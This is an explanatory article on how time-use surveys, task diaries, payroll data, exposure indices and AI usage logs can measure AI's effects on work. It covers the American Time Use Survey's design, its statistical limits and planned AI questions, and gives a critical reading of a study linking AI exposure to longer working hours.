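# Time-use surveys and task diaries as instruments for tracking AI's effects on work

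## What are the main ways to measure AI's effects on work?

Time-use surveys and task diaries record how people spend their time. In a time-use survey, a representative sample of people report their activities over a whole day. The main American example is the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has run since 2003. In a task diary, workers write down each task they do in their job and how long it took, either during the work or soon after. Economists, governments and technology companies now want to know whether, where and how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is changing what people do at work and at home, and both methods can help answer that.

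Most research on AI's effects on work uses data other than time-use surveys and task diaries. *The Empirical Economics of AI*, Aguirre's catalog of data sources from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists seven kinds, including surveys of AI adoption, scores for how far AI could affect an occupation, employment statistics, and AI companies' records of how people use their products. Diaries are not among the seven. Whether they would add anything depends on which change a researcher is looking for, since AI can alter a job in several ways.

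### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A task is a piece of work with some output, such as a drafted contract or a checked invoice. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, explains that tasks are bundled because it is usually more efficient for the same person to do all of them. If some tasks drop out, the rest of the job changes too. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030 from the company that makes the Claude AI systems, treats every job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse, for instance, has some tasks that AI doesn't change, some that it helps with, some that it takes over, and some that are new.

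When AI speeds up a task, a worker may spend less time on it and more on other tasks, without any change in the length of the working day. The day may also get shorter, or longer if the employer expects more. The employer may need fewer people, or more if cheaper output brings in new customers. Some work may also move between paid and unpaid time, as when an employee corrects AI output after hours. These changes need not happen together. In the short run, the mix of tasks can change a great deal while hours and headcount stay the same, because employers take time to redesign jobs and adjust staffing.

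The number of tasks that AI can do also doesn't determine what happens to a job. Garicano, Li and Wu observe in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labor markets price jobs rather than tasks, so AI's effect depends on how costly it is to split a task off from the rest of the job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, another theoretical paper, describes a case in which bundling protects a senior job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. A researcher who follows only the senior worker would find that person still employed in a slightly different job and miss the loss of the other role.

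Substitution means that AI does work a paid person would otherwise have done. Augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does the task. Identifying substitution depends on what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe directly. If a shopkeeper has AI write a newsletter that she would never have paid anyone to write, there is no substitution, even though the newsletter looks the same as one that replaced paid work.

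Researchers do not all use "automated" and "augmentative" the same way. Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation with Claude as automated when the user hands over a task with little further input, either in a single instruction or in rounds of correction. This describes the style of the exchange, and an automated conversation may not replace any worker. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the same classification but says "complementary" instead of "augmentative", because growth economists already use "augmenting" for technology that multiplies the effective amount of labor.

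Shadow work is necessary work that nobody is paid to do, such as job tasks that people do outside paid hours or services that customers now do themselves. AI could add to it by producing drafts that somebody has to check in the evening, or reduce it by handling a household's paperwork.

### What each instrument observes

**Time-use surveys.** A time diary is one respondent's record of a day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) describes how interviewers phone one person per household and go through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. They record each activity, its duration and, except for sleep and other personal care, where the person was and with whom. Because the main activities must total 24 hours, more time on one means less on another. The activity codes are detailed for life at home but coarse for the job. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics'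 *ATUS 2025 Lexicon*, repairing a car for someone outside the household has its own code, while everything a person does as part of a main job falls under "Work, main job".

**Task diaries.** A task diary divides that single code into separate tasks. Workers list each task, how long it took and, if the researchers ask, whether they used AI for it. Keeping a diary takes effort, which limits how many people will do it and for how long. Some researchers instead use time-stamped activity records that office or monitoring software collects automatically. These require no effort from workers but leave out whatever happens away from the screen.

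**Recall questions** ask for a total or an estimate. *You were doing what?*, a Welcome to the Jungle interview about the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), gives the typical form: "How much time did you spend last week on work?" Such questions are cheap and fit into almost any survey. The monthly Current Population Survey (CPS), the main source of US employment figures, relies on them.

**Exposure indices.** An exposure index scores how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. Researchers usually start from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. People or AI models rate the tasks, and researchers combine the ratings into a score for the occupation. In an example from economists at Anthropic, AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom, so teachers count as less exposed than people who can do their whole job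 remotely. Readers often mistake exposure for displacement, actual adoption or a forecast of wages, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) distinguishes it from all three.

**Payroll data** are employers' records of who is employed, in which job and at what pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six US workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). The records do not depend on anybody's memory, but they contain nothing about AI, so researchers have to attach an exposure score to each worker's occupation. Job titles are missing for roughly 30 percent of workers in the ADP sample, and the researchers fill them in from the same worker's other months where they can.

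**Usage logs.** A usage log is a firm's record of what people ask its AI systems to do, which the firm sorts into tasks and publishes in aggregate. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google does the sorting. Software removes identifying details, separates work from everything else, summarizes each conversation and groups similar summaries. It then matches the work groups to O\*NET tasks and the others to ATUS activities. The logs show directly how people use AI, but not what became of the output or whether the user saved time.

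### A paralegal's Tuesday

On a Tuesday in March 2026, a hypothetical paralegal works 8.5 hours at her law firm's office, the Bureau of Labor Statistics average for full-time employees on a weekday they work. During the day she has AI draft documents that a junior colleague used to write, and in the evening she spends 40 minutes at home checking the drafts. AI substitutes for the junior colleague's work and augments the paralegal's, since she still has to get the documents into shape for the lawyers but now has AI's help. The 40 minutes at home are unpaid shadow work.

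If she were in the ATUS sample for that day, an interviewer would call on Wednesday. Her diary would show 8.5 hours of work at the workplace and 40 minutes of work at home, 9 hours and 10 minutes in all. The evening work would be identifiable because coders at the Bureau of Labor Statistics keep place separate from activity. But ATUS interviewers record only one main activity at a time and, except for childcare, do not collect what else people are doing. If she had checked the drafts while watching television and named television as her main activity, the 40 minutes would count as leisure. In either case, the diary would not show the drafts, the AI system or the junior colleague, and the work code does not separate paid minutes from unpaid ones.

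A task diary could separately record the time a worker spends instructing the AI system, correcting its drafts at the office, and working for 40 minutes at home in the evening. A researcher could compare it with a diary from before the firm adopted AI to see how the worker's day had changed. But the diary would miss the work a junior colleague lost unless that colleague kept one too, and it would miss the evening work if the form covered only office hours.

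A recall question would record Tuesday only as part of a weekly total. If asked how many hours she worked last week, she might multiply 8.5 by five and round to 42 or 40, and she might or might not count the evening. Asking how much time AI saved her would be even odder, since she never used to write those documents herself.

An exposure index would have the same entry for paralegals whether her firm used AI daily or not at all, so it would contain nothing about that Tuesday. In the law office, AI now prepares documents and the paralegal does more reviewing. O\*NET's entry for *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* doesn't show this shift because it combines preparing, editing and reviewing legal documents into one task.

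In the payroll data, her job and salary would be unchanged. If the firm dismissed the junior colleague, or left the post empty after a resignation, the headcount would fall by one. Payroll data would show that loss more plainly than any of the other instruments, but not the reason for it. The data would not include the 40 minutes, because nobody paid for them.

The contents of a usage log depend on the product. If she typed her request into a public chatbot, the company behind it would hold both the request and the draft. Its software would probably match them to a legal task, and the conversation might well count as automated under Anthropic's definition. The company could not be sure that she was a paralegal; Anthropic notes that it cannot conclusively identify its users' jobs. It would also have no record of the junior colleague, or of drafts she read on paper at the kitchen table. If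 the AI system were built into her firm's office software, there might be no record of her request or the draft either. Google's first ATLAS data exclude Google Workspace, its office suite, and the content of requests that other firms' software sends to Google's models through paid connections.

### Yardsticks for comparing the instruments

An instrument's usefulness for a given purpose depends on what it observes, whom it covers, how often it produces new figures, how soon those figures are available, and whether researchers can trace changes in them to AI.

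Goldschlag (2026) points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the unit observed has to fit the question. Surveys of workers are good for asking about their own activities but bad for asking about the reasons for layoffs. A paralegal can report how she spent her evening, but only her employer knows why nobody replaced her junior colleague. Wording also matters, partly because some people use AI inside other software without realizing it. When the Census Bureau broadened its question to firms in November 2025, from AI use in producing goods and services to AI use in any business function, the reported rate of use jumped.

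Coverage involves a trade-off between breadth and detail. The CPS reaches more than 65,000 households and represents the whole country, but Goldschlag considers it too small to study groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25. The ADP sample is large enough, but it includes only one payroll company's clients, few of which are very small firms. Usage logs cover only people who use AI. Workers who lose their jobs drop off their employer's payroll but remain in the population that household surveys sample.

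| Instrument | Whom it covers | How often | How late | Is AI use in the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-use survey (ATUS) | About 6,100 people aged 15 and over in 2025, nationally representative | Interviews all year, results once a year | 6 to 18 months | Not for paid work |
| Task diary | Workers whom researchers recruit | Whenever researchers repeat it | Varies by study | Yes, if researchers ask |
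| Recall question (CPS) | More than 65,000 US households | Monthly | A few weeks | No, though other surveys include it |
| Exposure index | Occupations, not individual people | Whenever researchers redo the scores | No fixed schedule | No, only potential use |
| Payroll data (ADP sample) | 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees | Monthly | About two months | No |
| Usage log | Users of one company's products | Company's choice, from two-week samples to daily sampling | About three months for Google's first release | Yes |

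BLS released the 2025 ATUS results on June 25, 2026, almost 18 months after the January 2025 diaries. On the same schedule, the paralegal's Tuesday would enter the published averages in mid-2027, while payroll figures for March 2026 could be out by that May. Because AI is changing so fast, Aguirre would rather have simple questions every month than detailed ones every year. But timely data often come from private companies, and Goldschlag warns that a company may stop publishing its figures whenever doing so is no longer profitable.

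Tracing a change to AI is harder than any of this. As Yank-Jacobs (2026) explains in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, economists can learn from monthly jobs figures what happened but not why. They usually address this by comparing workers in occupations more exposed to AI with workers in less exposed ones. A general downturn should affect both groups, so a gap that opens between them may be an effect of AI. But something else may have affected the exposed occupations at the same time. Goldschlag gives the example of remote work, which is common in many of the same jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their payroll findings as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused.

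Researchers can also ask employers whether AI led them to hire or dismiss anyone. Goldschlag expects the answers to be informative at first but less so over time, as firms reorganize around AI and can no longer separate its effect from that of their other changes. To establish that the junior colleague lost a job because of AI, a researcher would want evidence that the drafting had moved to AI, staff records from before and after, and a similar law firm that had not adopted AI. Even that comparison could mislead, because firms that choose to adopt AI may already have been changing in different ways from those that don't.

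## How does a national time-use survey work, and how small a change can it detect?

A survey can help show whether AI changed working time only if the change is large enough to stand out from the ordinary differences between people's days. The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) collects one day from each of about 6,100 people a year. That sample is large enough to describe how the country spends its time, but too small to detect a shift of a few minutes within one group of workers.

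### From a household to a list of codes

The Census Bureau conducts the ATUS for BLS. Each month it draws a sample of households that have finished their eighth and last interview for the CPS, the monthly employment survey, and picks one person aged 15 or over at random from each. Nobody else in the household may answer for that person. Because the CPS has already collected age, education and occupation, ATUS interviewers can concentrate on the diary day. They call two to five months after the last CPS interview and ask about occupation again only if the person has changed jobs or started work since.

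The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assigns each person in the sample a day of the week in advance. If an interviewer can't reach someone on the first scheduled day, they try again on the same day of the week in up to seven later weeks. Fixing the day keeps response rates more even across the week and lets BLS collect extra weekend diaries. Each weekday gets 10 percent of the sample and each weekend day gets 25 percent. BLS then weights the diaries so that weekdays count for about five-sevenths of the total, as in a real week. The extra weekend diaries make the weekend figures more accurate, but they leave only half the sample for weekdays, when people do most of their paid work.

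During the call, the interviewer types each activity into a grid, and the software calculates how long it lasted. The interviewer records the place using one of 24 location codes. After the diary, the interviewer asks follow-up questions to identify which activities were work, volunteering or care for an elderly person, and when the respondent had a child under 13 in their care while doing something else. Coders then give each activity a six-digit code. The first two digits identify one of 17 major categories, such as household activities or work, and the other four identify a more specific activity within it.

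The survey records a respondent's day as a short list of activities. The example day in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Data Dictionary* (2026) has ten records, two of which run from 8 a.m. to noon and from 1:30 to 5:30 p.m. If those two were office work, the file would show eight hours of the respondent's job as two lines with the same code.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* uses the code "Work, main job" for activities such as reading e-mail, writing memos, designing a website, marking assignments, phoning customers and taking a training course. Playing golf with clients and having lunch with them each have a separate code. An analyst can therefore distinguish business lunches from memo writing, but can't separate memo writing from reading e-mail, although AI is far more likely to change memo writing than business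 lunches.

Activities outside the job have finer codes, but these describe an activity's purpose rather than the tool used. Ordering groceries through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, counts as grocery shopping, and using it to make a shopping list counts as household planning. By the same logic, doing a tax return with a chatbot's help would count as "financial management". If AI made tax returns quicker, the minutes under that code would fall, but the diary wouldn't show that AI was the reason.

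The diary also misses some activities because it records only one main activity at a time. When respondents mention two at once and can't say which was the main one, the interviewer records whichever they mentioned first. The survey makes an exception for childcare, which suggests how much the rule can hide. In 2025, adults living with a child under 13 had a child in their care for 5.1 hours a day while mainly doing something else. BLS collects nothing comparable for AI. If the paralegal set an AI system to search case files and spent the next hour in a meeting, her diary would include only the meeting, recorded as work.

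Respondents may leave short activities out of the diary altogether. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has been considering an online version, and its *Appendix B Online Survey* is the script for one of the tests. Participants list what they did yesterday in either 15 or 22 boxes, then choose reasons for anything they left out. The options include that the activity was too short, that they combined it with another, and that they were doing two things at once. All three would apply to a two-minute request to a chatbot.

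### Diaries compared with recalled hours

Although diaries are this coarse about work, researchers use them to measure working hours mainly because people are not very good at adding up their own weeks. Before the ATUS began, the universities of Maryland and Michigan collected American diaries at intervals from 1965 to 2001. *The Overestimated Workweek?* (1994), by John Robinson and Ann Bostrom, compared diaries from this period with people's estimates of their weekly hours. The estimates were higher, and the gap was widest among people who claimed the longest weeks. When Robinson and three colleagues repeated the comparison in 2011, people who claimed to work 75 hours or more were overestimating by about 25 hours.

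Comparisons of this kind exaggerate the problem. Most respondents keep a diary for a single day, so researchers assemble a typical week from different people's days. Sorting people by the hours they claim also creates a bias. Some of those who claim 75 hours have overestimated, while those who underestimate end up in other groups. The top group would therefore look like overestimators even if errors across the whole workforce cancelled out.

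Harley Frazis and Jay Stewart, economists at BLS, reached a milder conclusion in *What Can Time-Use Data Tell Us About Hours of Work?* (2004). They found that average hours in the ATUS and the CPS were close for the weeks that the CPS asks about. But the CPS generally asks about the week containing the 12th of the month, which misses most public holidays, so its estimates are too high for the year as a whole.

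A constant error would matter little for tracking AI's effects, because it would cancel out in year-to-year comparisons. But AI might change the error. Someone who used to need 42 hours to finish her work and now needs 39 might answer "40" in both years because those are her contracted hours. Diaries would show the earlier finish if enough people kept them.

### How large a change has to be

The smallest detectable change is the smallest true change that a sample of a given size would usually reveal. By convention, researchers aim to detect it four times out of five and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. To calculate it for AI's effect on working hours, a researcher needs to know the number of diaries and how much working time varies from person to person.

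Half of 6,100 interviews gives about 3,050 weekday diaries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in 2025 employed people worked 5.02 hours on an average day and the whole population worked 3.03 hours, or 60 percent as much. This implies that about 60 percent of the diaries, or about 1,800, come from employed people. Suppose that a quarter of these, 450, come from people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and the other 1,350 from other workers.

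BLS doesn't publish the standard deviation of hours worked, the usual measure of spread, in its annual release, but the release contains enough to check a guess of four hours. On an average weekday in 2025, 80.5 percent of employed people worked, for an average of 8.02 hours, and the rest worked none. If everyone who worked had put in exactly 8.02 hours, the standard deviation across all employed people would still be 3.2 hours. For it to be four, the standard deviation among those who did work would have to be 2.7 hours, which is plausible when some of them do a short shift and others work late.

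The comparison is between changes. A researcher calculates how much average hours moved between two years in the exposed occupations, does the same for everyone else, and subtracts one from the other. There are four averages in that calculation, each with its own sampling error:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × 4 hours × √(1/450 + 1/1,350 + 1/450 + 1/1,350) = 0.86 hours

The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. The smallest detectable change is then about 52 minutes a weekday, or 13 percent of the 6 hours 27 minutes that employed people work on an average weekday, including those who did not work that day. With the 10 percent risk of a false alarm that BLS generally accepts, it is 46 minutes. The true threshold is probably higher than both figures, because BLS gives some diaries more weight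 than others, and unequal weights make the estimates less precise.

Surveys that ask workers directly suggest that AI saves roughly 2 percent of all work hours, or about 8 minutes a weekday. To detect a year-to-year change of 8 minutes, the ATUS would need about 45 times as many diaries, or some 270,000 interviews a year. Even if the whole saving went to the exposed quarter of workers and they took every saved minute off work, their day would be only 31 minutes shorter, well under the 52 minutes needed for detection. In practice, many people will fill the saved time with other tasks, so their hours will not change.

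Combining several years of diaries helps, but slowly, because the threshold falls only with the square root of the sample.

| Diaries compared | Smallest detectable change per weekday |
|---|---|
| One year before AI, one year after | 52 minutes |
| Five years before, one year after | 40 minutes |
| Two years before, two after | 37 minutes |
| Three years before, three after | 30 minutes |
| Five years before, five after | 23 minutes |

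With three years on each side, the survey could just about detect the favorable case. Detecting an 8-minute change would take around 45 years on each side. Pooling also makes it harder to see when a change happened. If AI's effect on hours were small in 2025 and large in 2027, an average over the three years would understate the effect in 2027, and nobody could calculate that average until 2028. Even so, pooling is the only practical way to use the ATUS for this purpose, and research linking AI exposure to the diaries relies on many years of them.

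Researchers can also leave out people who did no work on their diary day. This lowers the standard deviation to 2.7 hours and the threshold to about 39 minutes, even though fewer diaries remain. But it would miss any effect of AI on how many days people work, such as a move to a four-day week.

The survey collects too few diaries to track single occupations. An occupation with 400,000 members, in a workforce of 167 million, would contribute four or five weekday diaries a year. Even for sales workers, who numbered nearly 14 million, BLS withheld the share who worked on an average weekday in 2025 because the estimate did not meet its publication standards.

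The ATUS can detect smaller changes in activities at home, because everyone in the sample contributes and the amounts vary less. Household management, which includes paperwork and paying bills, took an average of 10 minutes a day in 2025, and about 19 percent of people did some on a given day. If the standard deviation is around 43 minutes, twice the minimum that those figures imply, the survey could detect a change of a little over 2 minutes between two years, or about a fifth of the total. The clearest changes in the published figures took a decade. For example, time spent playing games or using a computer for leisure rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025.

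The recall questions in the CPS reach more people than the ATUS diaries but measure hours less accurately. Suppose the CPS yields answers from 50,000 workers a month, again with a quarter in exposed occupations, and that weekly hours have a standard deviation of 12. The same formula gives a smallest detectable change of about half an hour a week, or 6 minutes a weekday. One month of the CPS before and one after could then detect the 2 percent saving that a year of the ATUS on each side would miss, but only if people noticed that their hours had fallen and reported the lower number.

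The ATUS sample is unlikely to grow. In Woods and Denton (2025), *Comments received in regulations.gov on the American Time Use Survey*, two Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) staff members respond to a suggestion to enlarge it by saying that the budget does not allow it. The number of interviews is falling instead. The *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey*, which BLS wrote in 2025 to renew the survey's approval, assumed 8,520 interviews a year, but interviewers completed about 6,100 in 2025. With 8,520, the one-year threshold would have been 44 minutes. BLS is working on letting people answer online, which might raise response rates, but it has not set a date.

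### The 2025 shutdown and the wait for results

The federal government shutdown caused part of the 2025 shortfall by halting the ATUS from October 1 until November 13. Each interview covers the previous day, so there are no diaries for September 30 through November 11. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown*, the agency did not extend the eight-week calling period for people whose turn fell in those weeks. Interviewers worked extra hours afterwards, but response rates in the affected group stayed low.

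BLS weighted the diaries from November 12 to December 30 to represent the whole fourth quarter, including the six weeks with no data. The agency says it cannot measure how much this distorted the results, but notes that time use has historically varied little by season.

The gap could distort estimates of AI's effect on working hours, because the seven weeks that remain include Thanksgiving and Christmas. BLS groups those holidays with weekends, but not the days of leave that people take around them. If office workers take more of that leave than shop or hospital staff, the reweighted figures would show shorter hours in the occupations most exposed to AI, for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers could avoid this by leaving out the fourth quarter of every year, but losing a quarter of the diaries would raise the threshold from 52 minutes to about 60.

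Quarterly figures can also take up to 18 months to appear, because BLS publishes them only once a year, with the annual figures. BLS advises against using the ATUS to follow current employment trends, because the survey has a much smaller sample than the CPS and its results arrive late.

### The AI questions planned for 2027

BLS now wants to add questions about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) announced the plan in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on July 10, and took comments until September 8. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) reproduces the agency's reasoning. No federal survey links people's use of AI to a detailed record of their activities, and BLS thinks the ATUS is the right place to do it. The questions would run for two years from January 2027 and cover four things:

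- whether people have used AI tools
- the tasks they use them for
- how use differs between demographic and occupational groups
- how use relates to time spent on work, education, household tasks and leisure

BLS would release the answers as data files for outside researchers to analyze. Some politicians want data of this kind. A bill that Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced in May would have the Department of Labor create a public resource with workforce data, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026).

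The announcement did not include the wording of the questions, but BLS offered a draft to anyone who asked. In July, BLS was still seeking approval to use the questions from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which has to approve new federal surveys. The last ATUS renewal, which changed no questions, took about six months, from the first public notice on March 28, 2025, to approval on September 29. At the same pace, approval for the AI questions would come around January 11, 2027, after the planned start.

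BLS calls the new questions a module, meaning a temporary set that interviewers ask after the regular survey. Modules need a sponsor to pay for them. Woods and Denton explain that BLS can't regularly repeat its module on leave and flexible work without a sponsor. The AI questions might therefore end after 2028, even if they prove useful.

How much they reveal depends on a choice that BLS has not made public. Interviewers could ask general questions, such as whether the person has used AI in the past week and what for. The answers would describe AI users but would not show which hours involved AI. Alternatively, interviewers could go back through the diary and ask which activities involved AI. They already do something similar for eldercare, and the data file marks each activity that counted as care. A diary marked this way would be far more informative about home life, since it could show,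 for example, that AI played a part in 20 minutes of bill-paying. It would be less informative about work, because if an eight-hour workday is recorded in two lines, both could be marked for AI whether it helped for five minutes or seven hours.

Under either design, the module would measure adoption well. About 3,700 employed people a year would answer. If 40 percent said they used AI, the true figure would probably lie within 2 percentage points of that, and the module would usually detect a rise of about 3 points from 2027 to 2028.

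The module would be much less able to measure how AI affects people's hours. If a third of workers use AI, the smallest difference in hours between users and non-users that two years of weekday diaries could detect would be about 24 minutes. The two groups would also differ in other ways. On an average weekday in 2025, employed people with a bachelor's degree worked about 22 minutes more than those with only a high school diploma, including people who did not work that day. If AI users have more education, as seems likely, that alone could account for most of a detectable difference. Researchers can adjust for education, but not for everything that leads someone to start using AI.

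Comparing the same workers before and after they adopted AI would avoid much of this problem, but the ATUS interviews each person only once. The module also starts too late to provide a baseline from before AI tools spread. Such a comparison would also rely on people knowing when they use AI, and many don't when it is built into other software.

BLS published findings from its 2024–25 module on leave and job flexibility on August 26, 2026, eight months after the period ended. On that schedule, full results on AI would probably appear around August 2029, unless BLS released the first year separately.

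### Time-use surveys in other countries

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts at least 32 other countries that collect time-use data. It designed its own activity codes after studying foreign ones, especially Australia's, so that researchers could broadly compare countries. The American survey's main advantage is that it collects data continuously, while most comparable European surveys are run much less often.

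Britain carried out full national time-use surveys in 2000–01 and 2014–15, and its Office for National Statistics has also run shorter online diary surveys since 2020. In the 2014–15 survey, household members aged 8 and over filled in diaries in ten-minute slots for one weekday and one weekend day. They could enter a second activity alongside the main one and mark whether they were using a smartphone, tablet or computer. This form would have recorded more of the paralegal's evening than the ATUS does. If she checked drafts on a laptop while watching television, she could have entered both activities and marked the device. A similar box could record AI use, but the survey predates today's AI systems.

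The Harmonised European Time Use Surveys are national surveys that follow common guidelines from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. They also use ten-minute slots and record a second activity. Rounds have taken place around 2000, 2010 and 2020. The guidelines for the latest round date from 2018, so they have no item on AI. If the interval stays the same, the next round would come around 2030, and researchers could compare diaries from before generative AI spread with diaries from well after. However, the pandemic disrupted daily life in 2020 and 2021, so diaries from those years are a poor baseline for studying work. There would also be no round in between to show when a change happened.

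## What have time diaries shown about AI and working hours?

The ATUS won't ask about AI before 2027, but its data files already give each respondent's occupation, so researchers can match the diaries to AI exposure scores. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) did this with twenty years of diaries in *AI and the Extended Workday*. They found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours, and that the gap widened in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. No other published study appears to link a national time-use survey to AI exposure for any country, so the diary evidence on AI and working hours depends almost entirely on this one paper.

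### From one day to a working week

The diaries run from 2004 to 2023. The paper's introduction gives the survey's size as about 26,400 participants a year, but that is the number of people the Census Bureau sets out to interview. On average, only about 11,200 a year have responded, according to the paper's data section. The researchers exclude people younger than 16 or older than 65, full-time students under 25, members of the armed forces and anyone with no recorded occupation, which leaves 131,324 people over the twenty years. They also exclude the technology sector, because they want to study workers who use AI rather than those who invent it. The final sample is 124,385 people, or about 6,200 a year.

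To get weekly hours, the researchers multiply the work in each person's diary day by seven. The paralegal's 9 hours and 10 minutes on a Tuesday would become a 64-hour week, while a Sunday off would become a week of zero hours. At least a quarter of the sample has zero weekly hours, and another quarter has 59.5 or more. The weighted average is still correct, but nobody in the data reported a whole week's work. The paper's largest main result, an extra 3.75 hours a week, means 32 extra minutes on an average day, weekends included.

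### Two exposure scores

To test ChatGPT's effect, Jiang and colleagues use a score that Andrea Eisfeldt and three colleagues published in 2023. The score is the share of an occupation's tasks that ChatGPT, alone or with software built on it, could speed up substantially without lowering quality.

For the full twenty years they build their own score from patents. They start with 905,667 AI patents granted between 2000 and 2023 and keep roughly the top 1 percent by citations, about 9,000. They give a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the title and abstract of each patent, together with the O\*NET task list of each occupation in the same year, and ask it to rate the overlap from 1 to 10. The model also labels each patent as a complement to the occupation's work, a substitute for it, or neither. For retail salespeople, for example, a patent for recommending products from customers' browsing histories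 scored 7 and counted as a complement, while one for checking risky payments scored 6 and counted as a substitute. The researchers add up the ratings over five years of patents and rank the occupations from 1 to 100 each year. Computer and information systems managers are near the top, and barbers and dancers are near the bottom.

The ranking covers two decades, so much of what it measures is older than today's AI. The influential patents the paper lists include Microsoft's auto-completion from 2002 and Apple's multi-touch gestures from 2013. An occupation ranked high in 2010 if its tasks resembled what software companies were then inventing, which is closer to exposure to computers in general than to AI.

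### Longer hours in more exposed occupations

The ChatGPT test compares 2022 with 2023. It asks whether hours rose more in occupations with higher scores, after allowing for each occupation's usual hours, the month, the day of the week, and anything that affected a whole state or industry in a given year. It also adjusts for age, sex, education, race, marriage and number of children. Each step up the 100-step ranking went with 0.075 more hours of work a week:

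extra work = 0.075 hours × 50 steps = 3.75 hours a week

The 50 steps span the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours over that range. The twenty-year results are smaller, and they shrink as the comparison becomes stricter.

| Comparison | Diaries | Extra work a week, 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023, ChatGPT score | 8,148 | 3.75 hours |
| 2004–2023, patent score, across occupations | 124,059 | 2.25 hours |
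| Same, allowing for exposure to robots, routine work and offshoring | 124,059 | 1.8 hours |
| Same as 2.25-hour row, but within occupations over time | 124,059 | 1.15 hours |
| Within occupations, without unemployed people | 118,732 | 1.0 hour |
| Within occupations, hourly-paid workers only | 58,854 | 1.65 hours |

The 2.25 hours may partly reflect that managers and engineers have long worked more than barbers. The comparison within occupations removes such permanent differences by measuring whether hours grew in occupations that climbed the ranking. Its estimate is about half as large, and that is for a climb of 50 places, which would be a very large move for any occupation.

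According to Emory Business' *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025), a summary from Jiang's university, someone who moves to a job with high AI exposure works 3.5 hours longer a week. The data can't show that, because the researchers compared different people and didn't observe anyone before and after a job change.

The loss of leisure came almost entirely from activities away from screens. Within occupations, workers lost about an hour of leisure a week over the twenty years. Roughly half of that was eating, sleeping and personal care, which the researchers count as leisure beyond the first seven hours a day. Time on television, games and recreational computing did not change. Screens took a larger share of leisure only because the rest shrank, although the introduction describes workers as moving their leisure toward screens.

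### Why AI might lengthen the working day

People usually expect a tool that speeds up tasks to shorten the day. Jiang and colleagues explain the opposite result with a standard economic model of an employer who can't observe effort directly and so pays partly by results. In the model, a worker's effort, which the researchers equate with hours, depends on three quantities:

effort = β × γ ÷ k

Here γ is how much an extra unit of effort produces, β is the share of output that goes to the worker as pay, and k is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. AI could lengthen hours by raising γ or β, but the effect also depends on how workers, employers and customers divide the gains.

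If AI makes an hour of work produce more, working another hour becomes more worthwhile. To test this, the researchers rank occupations by how far AI patents complement their tasks rather than substitute for them. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this ranking is associated with 2.8 more hours of work a week, compared with 2.25 for AI exposure in general. Hourly wages are 0.34 percent higher for each step up the ranking, which fits AI raising workers' value. Within occupations over time, though, the wage gain per step falls to 0.05 percent, so most of the difference arises because high-ranking occupations pay better anyway.

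**Monitoring.** An employer who can measure effort more accurately can safely tie more of a worker's pay to results, which raises β. To test this, the researchers use the spread of monitoring software after 2020 in 65 occupations whose work people can do from home. They have GPT-4o rate how much AI could help employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers in each occupation. After 2020, weekly hours rose by 2.2 more in occupations at the 75th percentile of this score than in those at the 25th. The score covers only what AI could do, and the researchers have no record of which employers installed monitoring software.

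**Bargaining power.** Workers who keep much of the gain from AI can take some of it as free time. If the gain goes to employers or customers, workers have less reason to cut back. This explanation needs a more elaborate model, because in the simple one a better outside job offer has no effect on effort. Where employers competed hardest for staff, as measured by vacancies relative to employment, the effect on hours was 2.9 hours smaller, enough to erase the roughly 2-hour effect found elsewhere. Employees in more exposed occupations also rated their employers 0.026 points lower on Glassdoor, a job-review site with a five-point scale. The difference is very small but consistent with workers gaining little.

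Self-employed people provide a check on the monitoring explanation because they have no boss to monitor them, so monitoring software should not affect their hours. Among them, the researchers find an effect of only about half an hour a week, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In an August 2025 draft, Jiang and colleagues called this "an effective placebo test".

The test is too small to justify that name. It uses 644 diaries, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 20 hours a week either way. The result is therefore compatible with monitoring having no effect on the self-employed, or an effect several times larger than the one for employees. When the researchers look only at software that directs workers, the estimate is higher for the self-employed than for employees. The December 2025 draft reports the same numbers but calls the test a "comparison test" and leaves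 it out of the introduction.

### What one year after ChatGPT can show

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the study's diaries end in December 2023, so the main result depends on comparing one year with the next. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 6.6 hours a week, which excludes zero but not an effect much smaller than the headline figure.

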